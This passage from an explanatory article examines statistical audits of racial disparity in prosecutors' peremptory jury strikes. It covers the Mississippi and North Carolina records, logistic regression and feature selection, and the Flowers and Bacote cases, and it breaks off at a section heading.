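# Auditing racial disparities in decisions with interpretable machine-learning models: what feature selection and decision trees can and cannot reveal

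## How a record of yes-or-no decisions is checked for racial disparity

An audit of racial disparity is a statistical study of past decisions, such as whether a prosecutor charged an arrested person or a lawyer removed a potential juror. Courts and agencies often record these decisions along with a few facts about each person. Researchers use the records to check whether decisions differed by race, and then whether the other recorded facts explain the difference. They usually use regression for the second step, but some now use interpretable machine-learning models, which are small enough for a person to read in full, such as a short list of weighted facts or a decision tree with a few branches. Researchers can fairly easily establish with such a model that race helps to predict a decision, but it is much harder to say how far this proves that race caused the decision or that the person who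 made it was biased.

An audit starts with a decision record, a table in which each row is one person or case. One column holds the outcome, which is 1 if the decision-maker took the action in question and 0 if not. The other columns hold race and any other recorded features. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020), for example, uses a table of 25,918 felony arrests in one large American county between 2013 and 2019. Of the people arrested, 14,686 were Black and 11,232 were non-Hispanic white. For each, the table lists features of the case and the prosecutors' final decision on charges.

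A record of jury selection in Mississippi has the same structure, and several teams have analysed it using different methods. Understanding the record requires some knowledge of how American lawyers pick juries.

### Peremptory strikes and the Batson rule

A court summons citizens at random and sends some of them to a courtroom for a particular case. There the judge and the lawyers question them, a stage called voir dire. The judge first removes people "for cause", usually because their answers suggest that they cannot be impartial. Each side may then remove a limited number of the remaining people without giving a reason, and each such removal is called a peremptory strike.

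In Mississippi, each side has six peremptory strikes in an ordinary criminal case and twelve when the state seeks the death penalty, according to *It's Still about Race* (DeCamp and DeCamp, 2020). The prosecution goes first, and the defence chooses only after the prosecution has accepted a full panel of twelve. The defence therefore never considers anyone the prosecution has struck, and prosecutors who have used all their strikes have to accept whoever comes next. So an audit of prosecutors should count only strike-eligible jurors, those the prosecution still had the chance to strike.

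The main legal limit on peremptory strikes comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). A Kentucky prosecutor had struck all four Black people on the panel, and an all-white jury then convicted a Black defendant of burglary. The Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids prosecutors to strike jurors because of their race, or on the assumption that Black jurors cannot judge a Black defendant impartially. Under *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), lower courts had required defendants to prove a pattern of such strikes across many cases, which few could do. *Batson* allowed a defendant to rely on the strikes in his own trial.

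The procedure has three steps. The defence first points to facts that raise an inference of a racial motive. The prosecutor must then offer a race-neutral reason for the strike. Finally, the defence may argue that this reason is a pretext, and the judge decides whether it was the real one.

Race-neutral reasons for striking a juror tend to be facts that a decision record includes as columns, such as whether the juror knows the defendant or has a relative with a conviction. An audit that takes these features into account therefore resembles *Batson*'s third step applied to hundreds of jurors at once, though it cannot settle the reason for any single strike. Individual *Batson* challenges seldom succeed. DeCamp and DeCamp cite a count of 114 *Batson* cases that North Carolina's appellate courts decided over about thirty years, in which the courts never found a substantive violation by the prosecution.

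One challenge that did succeed came from Curtis Flowers, a Black man whom Mississippi tried six times for the murder of four people at a furniture store in the town of Winona in 1996. The same prosecutor, Doug Evans, led every trial. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), seven of the nine justices voted to reverse the last conviction, and the opinion relied on four kinds of evidence:

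- Over the six trials together, the State had struck 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors whom it could have struck. (No information on the race of the potential jurors survives for the fifth trial.)
- At the sixth trial, the State struck five of the six Black potential jurors.
- At that trial the prosecution also questioned Black potential jurors far more than white ones.
- The State struck Carolyn Wright, a Black woman, and accepted white jurors in a similar position. It gave as one reason that she knew several defence witnesses. Wright had some connection to 34 people involved in the case, but three white jurors whom the State accepted had connections to 31, 27 and 18.

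The Court expressly declined to decide whether any one of these four facts, all from Flowers's own trials, would have been enough alone. The opinion lists statistics on a prosecutor's strikes and the history of strikes in past cases among the evidence a defendant may present. But the judgment did not rest on a regression or on the district-wide record journalists had collected. Dunn and Zhuo (2021), in *Detecting Racial Bias in Jury Selection*, nevertheless describe the journalists' findings as part of the supporting evidence in the case.

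Evans was also the prosecutor in *Pitchford v. Cain*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in May 2026 (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court rules for Black death row prisoner from Mississippi*). The Court ruled five to four for the prisoner on procedural rather than statistical grounds, because the trial judge had skipped *Batson*'s third step and the state's highest court had wrongly treated the objection as waived.

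### The Mississippi jury record

APM Reports, an American investigative newsroom that covered the Flowers case in its podcast *In the Dark*, compiled the district-wide record. Craft (2018), in *Mississippi D.A. Doug Evans has long history of striking Black people*, describes how. No complete list of trials existed for Mississippi's Fifth Circuit Court District, where Evans was the top prosecutor, so the reporters made one from records requests and the docket books of the district's eight courthouses. They found 418 trials between 1992 and 2017. They scanned more than 115,000 pages and searched each trial's file for the list of people summoned, each person's race, both sides' strikes, the final jury and a transcript of the jury questioning.

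Race was hard to determine because it was usually recorded only as a handwritten letter that a judge or court reporter had put beside a name. When the journalists could not read the letter, they entered "unknown" and stopped tracking that person. They found both race and strikes for 225 trials, 198 from jury lists and 27 more from transcripts. The other 193 trials were unusable because pages were missing or nobody had noted race.

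The 225 trials involved 6,763 potential jurors, of whom 61% were white and 39% Black, close to the makeup of the district. Judges and lawyers removed 1,342 of them for cause, and 57% of those were Black. The prosecution then struck 1,275 people, 71% of them Black. The defence struck 1,458, of whom 91% were white. The remaining 2,688 served as jurors or alternates, and 32% of them were Black. Because the two sides' strikes partly offset each other, someone who looked only at the seated juries would miss most of what happened during selection.

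The prosecution struck 49.8% of the Black jurors it could have struck and 11.2% of the white jurors it could have struck. The reporters repeated this comparison of strike rates by county, type of crime and race of the defendant, and found a gap every time.

For 89 trials they also had a complete transcript of the questioning. They coded each person's answers into more than 60 further features, such as whether the person had relatives in law enforcement, knew anything about the case or had ever faced a criminal accusation. Nearly all the later statistical work uses these answers and so depends on the 89 trials. These trials were included because their paperwork survived, so they are not a random sample of the 418. DeCamp and DeCamp count 23 of them as trials for murder, manslaughter or capital murder. Nobody can check whether prosecutors weighed answers in the same way in the other 329 trials.

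Studies of this record report different numbers of jurors, mostly because they follow different rules about whom to include.

| Jurors | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 14,874 | Everyone identified in all 418 trials | DeCamp and DeCamp |
| 6,763 | Potential jurors in the 225 trials with race and strike data | Craft |
| 3,545 | Potential jurors in the 89 trials with transcripts | DeCamp and DeCamp |
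| 2,542 | The same, without people who never faced a peremptory decision or whose race is unknown | DeCamp and DeCamp |
| 2,420 | Those among the 2,542 whom the prosecution could strike | DeCamp and DeCamp |

A count of 3,546 for the 89 trials is also in circulation, a difference of one person. To get from 3,545 to 2,542, DeCamp and DeCamp dropped 912 people struck for cause, 53 who were excused or absent, 20 whose removal had no explanation in the file, one of unknown status and 17 of unknown race. Guo (2026), in *Batson's Blind Spot*, works with a smaller group still, 2,282 jurors, and gives the availability of voir dire files as the reason. (Guo describes the source as having 89 trials and about 15,000 jurors, but the larger number belongs to all 418 trials.)

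### Raw and conditional disparity

The raw disparity is the difference in decision rates between racial groups before any adjustment. In the Mississippi record, prosecutors struck 49.8% of Black jurors and 11.2% of white jurors, a gap of nearly 39 percentage points. Dividing the rates instead shows that prosecutors struck Black jurors at almost four and a half times the rate for white jurors.

Statisticians often use odds instead of rates. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. With the rounded figures of 50% and 11%, the odds of a strike are 0.50/0.50 = 1 for a Black juror and 0.11/0.89 ≈ 0.124 for a white juror. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 8, while the ratio of rates is about 4.5. Both are correct, but an odds ratio of 8 does not mean that Black jurors were "eight times as likely" to be struck. The two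 ratios are nearly equal for rare events (rates of 2% and 1% give a ratio of rates of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02), but the difference grows as the event becomes more common.

A raw disparity may reflect a difference between the groups that mattered to the prosecutor. The conditional disparity is the difference in decision rates between people of different races who share the same recorded features. In *Nonparametric Assessment of Racial Disparities in Prosecutorial Peremptory Strikes*, Guo, Kennedy and Ben-Michael (2025) ask how Black and white jurors "of similar observable characteristics" fare.

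Craft gives a simple example. Among jurors who had faced a criminal accusation, the prosecution struck 96% of those who were Black and 60% of those who were white. The gap is 36 points, slightly narrower than the raw gap. The ratio of rates is 1.6, far below the raw ratio of 4.5. The odds of being struck are 24 for Black jurors and 1.5 for white jurors, so the odds ratio is 16, twice the raw figure. A claim that a disparity shrinks or grows after adjustment therefore needs to specify the scale.

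That comparison holds only one feature fixed. Sixty yes-or-no answers can combine in more than a billion billion ways, so hardly any two jurors will match on all of them. Researchers therefore need a model to estimate the comparisons that the data do not directly contain. Guo, for instance, adjusts for 120 features and estimates a remaining gap of 37 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 42.

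The adjustment is meant to account for confounders, which are features that are related to race and also influence the decision. Suppose a prosecutor ignores race, strikes 80% of the jurors who know the defendant and strikes 10% of everyone else. If half of the Black jurors but only 5% of the white jurors know the defendant, the prosecutor will strike 45% of Black jurors and 13.5% of white jurors. The raw disparity is large even though the conditional disparity is zero. A confounder can also hide a disparity, if the prosecutor favours a trait that is more common among Black jurors.

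The concern in this invented example also applies to real trials. When DeCamp and DeCamp modelled which jurors in the 89 trials were Black, the odds of being Black were 4.9 times as high for people who knew the defendant as for otherwise similar people who did not. The odds were 5.4 times as high for people with a past criminal accusation, and about half as high for people with family in law enforcement. DeCamp and DeCamp point out that many places remain segregated and that defendants are disproportionately Black, so a Black juror is more likely to know the defendant.

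A related difficulty comes from proxies, features that carry information about other features because they are correlated with them. Race may be a proxy for something unrecorded, such as income, and an effect of income can then appear in the model as an effect of race. Occupation or neighbourhood may also be a proxy for race, and adjusting for them can make a real racial difference look smaller than it is.

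### Logistic regression

The standard model for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression. Let p be the probability that the prosecution strikes a given juror, and let x₁, x₂, …, xₖ be the juror's features, each equal to 1 if the juror has the feature and 0 if not. The model is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds. The right side is a weighted sum, and fitting the model means finding the weights b₀ to bₖ that make the recorded decisions as probable as possible. Solving for p gives

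p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

which always lies between 0 and 1.

The model adds each feature's contribution to the log odds, which multiplies the odds themselves. If x₁ is 1 for a Black juror and 0 otherwise, changing x₁ from 0 to 1 while every other feature stays the same multiplies the odds of a strike by e^b₁, the odds ratio for race.

If race is the only feature, the Mississippi rates determine both coefficients. For white jurors the log odds are log(0.11/0.89) ≈ −2.09, so b₀ = −2.09. For Black jurors the odds are 1 and the log odds are 0, so b₁ = 2.09. The odds ratio is e^2.09, or about 8, as before. Adding other features changes b₁, because it then measures the difference in log odds between Black and white jurors who are alike on those features. The reporters' regression on the 89 trials gave an odds ratio of about 6½ for race.

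The model assigns race a single odds ratio for all jurors, but the effect on the probability of a strike depends on how likely the juror was to be struck otherwise. An odds ratio of 8 raises an 11% chance to 50%, a 60% chance to 92%, and a 1% chance to only about 7%. If the odds ratio itself differed between kinds of juror, a plain logistic regression would average over the difference unless the analyst added an interaction term.

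### Test data and AUC

A model with enough features will start to fit accidents of the data, such as an unusual answer that three people in one trial happened to share. To guard against this, researchers commonly split the record at random, fit the model on one part (the training data), and check its predictions on the rest (the test data). Dunn and Zhuo used 70% of the strike-eligible jurors for training and 30% for testing.

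The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of a model here. The prosecution struck 571 of the 2,420 eligible jurors in the 89 trials, so a model that predicts no strikes would be right 76% of the time. Most studies instead report the AUC, which medical papers call the C statistic. It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen struck juror as more likely to be struck than a randomly chosen juror whom the prosecution accepted. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

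One can estimate the AUC of a model that uses only race. In the 225 trials, about 71% of the jurors whom the prosecution struck were Black, compared with about 24% of those it could have struck but did not. If one juror is drawn at random from each group, the probability that the struck juror is Black and the accepted one is white is 0.71 × 0.76 ≈ 0.54, and the model ranks these pairs correctly. The probability that both are of the same race is about 0.39, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore about 0.54 + 0.20, or 0.74.

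A high AUC means that the decisions follow some pattern in the recorded features. If a prosecutor struck every juror with a convicted relative and nobody else, a model with that feature would have an AUC of 1, even if the prosecutor never considered race.

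## Conventional regression audits of jury strikes

The journalists at APM Reports ran the first regression on the Mississippi record themselves. They had coded 65 features for the jurors in the 89 trials with transcripts, and they shortened this list by backward stepwise selection, which starts from all features and drops the weak ones in rounds. They judged weakness by the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a coefficient at least as far from zero if the true coefficient were zero. The procedure had four steps:

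1. Fit a logistic regression with every feature.
2. Drop each feature whose p-value is above 0.1.
3. Fit the model again with the features that remain.
4. Drop each feature whose p-value is now above 0.05.

Seven features remained at the end, and race passed both cuts.

Craft gives its odds ratio as 6½, while O'Brien and Grosso (2023), in *Report on North Carolina Jury Selection Study*, give 6.67 and cite the journalists' methodology paper. The estimate itself is probably 6.67, and 6½ a loose rounding for general readers. The difference is too small to matter, but O'Brien and Grosso's statement that Black jurors were 6.67 times "more likely" to be struck can mislead, because the figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities.

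Craft states that the analysis does not prove that prosecutors struck jurors because of race. The prosecutors may have had reasons that do not appear in any transcript, and they declined the reporters' requests for interviews. Stepwise selection raises a separate concern about the facts that the transcripts do contain.

### Weaknesses of stepwise selection

The cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.05 are conventions. At 0.05, a feature with a p-value of 0.049 stays and one with 0.051 is dropped, although the evidence for the two is nearly the same. An analyst who chose 0.2 and 0.01 instead could get a different list that was just as justified.

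A feature's p-value also depends on which other features are in the model. Suppose that one column records whether a juror has a convicted relative and another whether the juror has visited someone in prison, and that mostly the same people answer yes to both. With both columns in the model, the data cannot show which answer the prosecutors reacted to. Both coefficients are then imprecise and both p-values may exceed 0.1. A rule that drops all such features at once removes the pair, even if either one alone would have been a strong predictor. Dropping one feature at a time avoids this, but then small accidents in the data may decide which of the two survives. Neither version looks at more than a tiny fraction of the possible models, since 65 features can form about 37 billion billion different subsets. (Exact methods, which search for the best subset of a given size, address this last problem.)

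If none of 60 features influenced strikes, about three would still be expected to have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The software does not adjust the final model's p-values for the search through these features.

Selecting features by p-value is a problem mainly because it can remove confounders, which are features related to both strikes and race. The p-value reflects how clearly a feature predicts strikes and doesn't account for its relation to race. A feature with a p-value of 0.12 may be much more common among Black jurors and so account for part of the racial gap. If the analyst drops it, its contribution moves into the coefficient for race.

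Suppose the stepwise procedure drops a feature that has a coefficient of 0.5 and applies to 40% of Black jurors and 10% of white jurors. The coefficient for race rises by about 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.15, which raises the odds ratio by about 16%. The coefficient for race in the Mississippi model is about 1.9, the natural logarithm of 6.67. If the true coefficient were zero, it would take about a dozen omissions of this size, all in the same direction, to produce one that large. The stepwise procedure could well have distorted the estimate, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

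The form of the model imposes a further limit, whichever features the analyst chooses. Because the model only adds up contributions to the log odds, two jurors who give the same answers but differ in race always differ in log odds by the coefficient for race, here 1.9, whether or not they have been accused of a crime. The raw odds ratios, 16 among accused jurors and about 8 among all jurors, give some reason to doubt that this difference is constant.

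An analyst can relax the assumption with an interaction term, the product of two features, with its own coefficient. If the term for "Black and accused" has the coefficient c, the effect of race is b for jurors without an accusation and b + c for those with one. But with about 65 features, there are more than 60 products involving race to test, and about 2,000 if the effect of race may depend on two other answers at once, so the analyst has to guess which ones to include.

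### The North Carolina capital study

Barbara O'Brien and Catherine Grosso, law professors at Michigan State University, applied the same kind of model to a larger record. Their study grew out of North Carolina's Racial Justice Act of 2009, which let death row prisoners challenge their sentences by showing that race had been "a significant factor" in jury selection. The study covered at least one jury selection for almost everyone who was on the state's death row in July 2010 or was sentenced to death in the following nine months. The resulting 176 capital proceedings, held between 1985 and 2011, included 7,532 strike-eligible jurors.

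O'Brien and Grosso recorded race more reliably than the Mississippi reporters could. Most jurors had stated their race on a questionnaire. For many of the others, coders searched sources such as voter registration records, usually without knowing whether the prosecution had struck the person. O'Brien and Grosso tested this search on jurors whose race they already knew from better sources. The coders identified a race for 1,655 of 1,897 people, and 97.9% of those identifications were correct. The race of only seven jurors in the study remained unknown.

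The other features took much more work to code, because two lawyers had to read each juror's answers independently and settle any differences. O'Brien and Grosso therefore coded these features only for a random 23% of the jurors statewide and for all 521 jurors in Prosecutorial District 11, which includes Johnston County.

A simpler comparison within the statewide sample preceded the regressions. It excluded everyone who had reservations about the death penalty, was unemployed, knew a participant in the trial, or had been accused of a crime or was close to someone who had. Among the rest, prosecutors struck 37.8% of the Black jurors and 18.3% of the others. The ratio of about 2.1 is almost the same as in the full record. This check doesn't assume additive effects, but it covers only four features and discards a third of the sample.

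The researchers began with a regression on race alone and tested nearly 100 candidate features, individually and in small groups. They then tried combinations of the stronger features, sometimes choosing the combinations themselves and sometimes letting the software add features step by step. The final statewide model contains race and eight other features. Reservations about the death penalty had the largest odds ratio, 13.7. The odds ratio was 10.6 for acquaintance with the defendant and 2.61 for race.

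They built separate models for the district, for Johnston County and for four cases that prosecutor Gregory Butler had tried. The raw odds ratios below follow from their strike counts.

| Group | Black jurors struck | Other jurors struck | Raw odds ratio | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statewide | 52.4% (650 of 1,240) | 25.8% | 3.2 | 2.61 (1.93 to 3.51) |
| District 11 | 51.4% (37 of 72) | 28.1% | 2.7 | 2.17 (1.14 to 4.15) |
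| Johnston County | 54.1% (20 of 37) | 28.5% | 2.9 | 4.12 (1.68 to 10.10) |
| Butler's four cases | 74.4% (29 of 39) | 21.4% | 10.6 | 10.31 (4.29 to 24.79) |

Adjusting for other features lowered the odds ratio statewide but raised it in Johnston County, so those features do not explain part of the gap everywhere. The Butler estimate needs particular care because it comes from only 39 Black jurors. That is too few to support a long list of features, and the model adjusts for only two: reservations about the death penalty and work in a helping profession such as nursing or teaching. The adjusted odds ratio is therefore close to the raw one, and its interval runs from about 4 to 25. The data show a large gap in these four trials but do not determine its size precisely. Expressed as a ratio of strike rates, the gap is about 3.5.

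O'Brien and Grosso studied only capital trials that ended in death sentences. They left out those that ended in life sentences, partly because fewer documents survive for them. O'Brien argued in court that the omitted trials could not refute the finding, because if prosecutors struck Black jurors less often in them, this would suggest that trials with more discrimination were more likely to end in death. That is a fair answer to whether race played a part in the trials studied, but it does not make the odds ratio of 2.61 a good estimate for all capital trials, since the study might then have selected the trials with the most discrimination.

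Butler tried eight capital cases, and a court later asked for the jury records of the four that the study had omitted. These four had also ended in death sentences, but they fell outside the study's dates or the defendants were no longer on death row. The ratio of strike rates averaged about 2.5 in these four and 3.9 in the four that the study had covered, although the numbers are too small to conclude much from the difference. Black jurors were struck at a higher rate in all eight cases.

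### Smith's check on the choice of features

Richard Smith, a statistician at the University of North Carolina, tested whether the result depended on O'Brien and Grosso's choice of features. He used backward selection with two standard criteria in place of p-values. Both reward a model for fitting the data and charge it for each coefficient. If L is the likelihood (the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded decisions), k the number of coefficients and n the number of jurors, they are

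AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L

and lower values are better. With about 1,000 jurors, log n is about 6.9, so BIC charges more than three times as much per coefficient as AIC. For a single feature, AIC works roughly like a p-value cut-off of 0.16 and BIC like one of 0.009. The two therefore produce lists of very different length from the same candidates.

| How the features were chosen | Other coefficients in the model | Odds ratio for race (95% interval) |
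|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and Grosso's own selection | 8 | 2.61 (1.93 to 3.51) |
| AIC, starting from 18 features that Smith thought plausible | 10 | 2.72 (2.01 to 3.69) |
| AIC, starting from 74 features | 32 | 2.41 (1.61 to 3.59) |
| BIC, starting from the wider set | 7 | 2.42 (1.75 to 3.34) |

The lists overlap only in part, but the odds ratio for race stays between 2.4 and 2.7, a small range compared with the width of each interval. Stepwise selection can keep an arbitrary set of features and still produce a stable estimate for race. O'Brien and Grosso had found something similar when they added four features that were missing for many jurors, including marital status and graduate education. The sample fell from 1,719 to 1,127, and the odds ratio fell from 2.61 to 2.41.

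However, all of these models use data from the same coding sheets. Their agreement shows that the result does not depend on which recorded features a model includes, but unrecorded features could still change it.

#### Separation

Smith's longer model also contains four strange estimates. One rare feature, labeled LawEnfOther in the data set, has a coefficient of −15.2 with a standard error of 553. Three others have coefficients between −14 and −17 and standard errors between 640 and 1,204. Taken literally, a coefficient of −15.2 means that the feature divides a juror's odds of a strike by about four million.

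The cause is separation, which arises when everyone with a certain feature has the same outcome. Suppose the prosecution struck none of the ten jurors with a certain feature, while similar jurors without it had a 20% chance of being struck. If the feature's coefficient is 0, the probability that none of the ten is struck is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. It rises to about 72% at −2 and about 98% at −5. A more negative coefficient always makes the recorded outcomes more probable, so no best value exists. The software stops when the improvement becomes too small to register, often around −14 or −15.

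A coefficient's standard error is large when the fit worsens only slightly as the coefficient moves away from its estimate. Near −14 the fit barely changes, so the standard error in the invented example is about 690, similar to those in Smith's output.

The software computes the p-value from the coefficient divided by its standard error. Here, −15.2 divided by 553 is about −0.03, which gives a p-value of 0.98. A rule like the one APM Reports used would drop the feature in the first round, even though it predicted the outcome perfectly in these data. AIC and BIC compare how well whole models fit, so they can keep such a feature, and even BIC, the stricter of the two, kept LawEnfOther.

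Separation in another feature has little effect on the estimate for race. The model's predicted probabilities for the few jurors with that feature are close to 0 or 1, so those jurors barely affect the odds ratio for race. Separation would be a serious problem if it occurred in race itself. For example, if a prosecutor struck every Black juror in a single trial, the estimated odds ratio would grow without limit. A milder form of the problem appears in the Johnston County model, where the odds ratio for jurors with ties to defence lawyers is 19.5, with an interval from 1.8 to 217.

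### The dispute over unrecorded features

A judge considered the North Carolina study in *State v. Bacote*. In 2009 a Johnston County jury had sentenced Hasson Bacote, a Black man, to death for a killing during a robbery, with Butler as the lead prosecutor. Bacote filed a claim under the Racial Justice Act in 2010, and the court heard evidence in early 2024. According to the North Carolina Superior Court's *Order Granting Relief Under the Racial Justice Act* (2025), the defence called O'Brien, Smith, the biostatistician Nandita Mitra and the psychologist Samuel Sommers to testify about the study, and the State called one witness, the Duke University statistician Fan Li.

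Li also found a statistically significant disparity after adjustment. Her main objection was that prosecutors may have reacted to features that nobody had coded, such as appearance, manner and body language. As evidence that the models missed something important, she pointed to their low R-squared, which in linear regression is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model accounts for. O'Brien and Grosso report an R-squared of 0.22 for the statewide model.

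The defence had a good answer on R-squared. Li conceded that the measure does not apply directly to logistic regression, and Mitra testified that it cannot reveal confounding in any case. A low value means that the recorded features predict strikes poorly. Unrecorded influences that are equally common among Black and other jurors make individual strikes harder to predict but do not create a racial gap.

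*Expert Report* (Mitra and Roy, 2023), written for the defence, also showed that most of an apparent drop in effect size came from a change of scale. Li had adjusted with propensity scores, a method that reweights the two groups until their recorded features match, and obtained a ratio of strike rates of 1.45. She compared this with O'Brien and Grosso's odds ratio of about 2.5, as if better methods had shrunk the effect. But strikes are common, so the odds ratio is bound to be larger than the ratio of rates. Mitra converted the regression result to a ratio of rates and got 1.62, and Mitra's own propensity-score estimate was 1.58.

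The two sides disagreed about how to classify body language. Mitra and Roy argue that appearance and manner cannot cause a person's race, so they are not confounders in the usual sense. These traits may follow from race, or from how prosecutors perceive it, so adjusting for them would remove part of what the analyst is studying. Mitra and Roy say the same of reservations about the death penalty, which they link to the history of discrimination against Black Americans. When they stopped adjusting for those reservations, their ratio rose from 1.58 to 1.75.

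This reply is less complete than the one on R-squared. Suppose that Black jurors more often seem hostile to the prosecution because of their experience with the police, and that a prosecutor strikes anyone who seems hostile. The hostility then follows from race in Mitra and Roy's sense, but the prosecutor could still have struck a white juror who seemed just as hostile. Whether this counts as a racial effect depends on the question being asked, and the regression estimate is the same either way. Mitra and Roy describe their estimate as an association, and they also argue that no unrelated feature is likely to be strong enough to explain it. By their calculation, such a feature would need a 2.9-fold association with both race and strikes. Li calculated 2.3 and thought a feature of that strength "highly plausible".

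Mitra and Roy also tested whether the effect of a juror's race varied with the defendant's race. Black jurors' strike rate was 1.58 times that of other jurors when the defendant was not Black, and 1.94 times when the defendant was Black. O'Brien and Grosso's statewide model has no term for this interaction, so it averages over the two situations. The higher ratio for Black defendants is consistent with prosecutors expecting Black jurors to sympathise with Black defendants, the assumption that *Batson* forbids. It is harder to explain by jurors' own traits, although a juror's manner might also change with the defendant.

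### The Bacote ruling

Judge Wayland Sermons ruled on 7 February 2025 that race had been a significant factor in strikes in Bacote's trial, in Butler's capital cases, in Johnston County and in District 11. He also found racial disparity in Johnston County's capital sentencing, where juries had sentenced every Black defendant to death while white defendants had a better than even chance of a life sentence. But he rejected the statewide claim because he thought the study lacked the necessary "precision and trustworthiness" at that level.

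His reasons for rejecting the statewide figures do not distinguish them very well from the local ones. He objected that the study had no record of nonverbal communication, that O'Brien was not a statistician, and that an observational study could not establish what caused the disparity. These objections apply equally to the local figures, which came from the same researchers and methods. He also cited the difference in size and scope between the data sets. The researchers coded every juror in the district but only a random sample statewide. Random sampling makes an estimate less precise without biasing it, and the statewide estimate is still the most precise of the four. Its interval is 1.9 to 3.5, compared with 1.7 to 10.1 for Johnston County.

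The order is also inconsistent about causation. Its introduction says the experts found "a strong causal association" between race and strikes, but a later paragraph says the study "fails to establish a causal connection".

The split makes more sense as a judgment about all the evidence, because locally the judge had much more than a regression. *The North Carolina Racial Justice Act at a Crossroads* (Smith and Weiss 2026) describes his findings. (Weiss represented Bacote until 2021.) At Bacote's trial, the State struck six of the eight Black jurors it could have struck. Butler said he removed five of them for their reservations about the death penalty, yet he accepted white jurors with similar reservations. The judge also heard that in another capital trial Butler had compared Black defendants to predators on the African plain, and he considered the history of racial exclusion in the county.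 Comparing particular Black and white jurors bears more directly on why Butler made these strikes than a regression does, since a regression estimates an average over many jurors.

The ruling had no practical effect on Bacote, because Governor Roy Cooper had already commuted his sentence to life without parole on 31 December 2024 and the Act offers only a life sentence. The State petitioned the North Carolina Supreme Court for review on 7 April 2025. The State argued that the commutation had made the case moot and that the judge should have dismissed it (Poggio, 2025, *NC Fights Bias Finding In Death Row Case After Clemency*). Bacote first replied that the State had no right to appeal (Fowler, 2025, *NC Can't Appeal Bias Ruling In Death Row Case, Justices Told*), but a week later he conceded the point about mootness. Law360's *Black Man Concedes Commutation Mooted Death Row Ruling* quotes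 his brief as accepting that the February order itself "is moot".

The case was still pending before the state's highest court when Smith and Weiss checked the docket in November 2025. More than a hundred other prisoners on death row have claims under the Act. If the court declares Bacote's case moot, Smith and Weiss expect the litigation to start again with a different prisoner. If the court reaches the merits, it could require proof that race mattered in the prisoner's own trial, or reconsider whether the remaining claims can go ahead.

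### What different laws require statistics to prove

Bacote's lawyers objected under *Batson* to all six strikes of Black jurors during the 2009 trial. The trial judge found enough evidence to require the prosecutor to explain the strikes, but decided that the defence had not proved intentional discrimination. Sixteen years later, the same strikes helped Bacote win under the Racial Justice Act, before a second judge who applied a different legal test.

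Under the U.S. Constitution, a defendant who alleges racial discrimination has to prove discriminatory purpose. The leading decision on statistical evidence is *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which a Black prisoner in Georgia relied on a study by the law professor David Baldus showing that Black defendants convicted of killing white victims were the most likely to be sentenced to death. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the figures indicated a discrepancy correlated with race, but ruled against him because he had not shown that the decision-makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. It suggested that legislatures were better placed to act on such studies.

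Courts applying *Batson* are more open to patterns of strikes, as the *Flowers* decision shows, but they must ultimately decide why a prosecutor struck a particular juror. In *State v. Tucker* (2023), the North Carolina Supreme Court considered an earlier version of O'Brien and Grosso's study under *Batson* and said that it had "no probative value". The justices objected that it counted strikes in which no court had found a violation. This is a weak statistical criticism. If courts rarely find violations, a study limited to those they found could not test whether they were missing any. The same court upheld no claim of discrimination against a juror of colour before 2020 and has upheld only one since, in *State v. Clegg* (2022).

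Under the Racial Justice Act, a prisoner had to show, on the balance of probabilities, that race was a significant factor in strikes in the county, the prosecutorial district, the judicial division or the whole state. Statistics alone could be enough, and the prisoner did not have to prove intent. A successful claim brought a lesser remedy than *Batson*, a life sentence instead of a new trial. The Act did not define "significant", and Judge Sermons accepted either practical or statistical significance. A conditional disparity from a regression comes close to showing directly whether race was a significant factor, whereas under *McCleskey* or *Batson* it can at most support an inference about purpose.

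In 2012 the legislature amended the Act to remove statewide claims, require proof from the prisoner's own case and make statistics insufficient by themselves. It repealed the Act in 2013. In 2020 the state's highest court held that neither change could apply to claims prisoners had already filed, so Bacote's claim could proceed under the original wording.

California's own Racial Justice Act has been in force since 2021. It applies when anyone involved in a trial acts with bias, "even unintentionally", according to California Courts Newsroom's *Nothing racist about wolf in sheep’s clothing, state Supreme Court rules* (2026). The state's Supreme Court has since narrowed the Act's scope, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *California Supreme Court Decisions on Racial Justice Act Claims Limit Relief* (2026).

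Two other rules, both of which Guo cites, change the test for individual strikes. Under Washington's General Rule 37, adopted in 2018, a judge must refuse a strike if an objective observer could view race as a factor in it. Under Section 231.7 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, passed in 2020, the test is whether there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would view race as a factor. Neither rule requires proof of intent to discriminate, and judges applying either one should consider whether the lawyer has struck members of one group disproportionately, in the present case or in earlier ones. A count of past strikes is relevant under these rules even without a regression.

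The Washington and California rules also affect which features a regression should include. Both treat some common reasons for strikes as presumptively invalid, including distrust of the police and a close relationship with someone who has been arrested or convicted. Both also restrict reliance on a juror's demeanour. O'Brien and Grosso adjusted for criminal accusations against people close to the juror because a prosecutor in North Carolina could offer them as a race-neutral reason. In Washington or California, the same adjustment would remove from the racial gap a part that the law presumes to be improper.

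## Sparse logistic regression with an exact choice of features

Backward stepwise selection looks at only a few of the possible subsets of features. An exact method finds the subset of a given size that fits the record best and proves that no other subset of that size fits better. Dunn and Zhuo applied software of this kind, called Optimal Feature Selection, to the Mississippi record to see whether race would still be chosen when the choice no longer depended on p-values and cut-offs.

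### The best-subset problem

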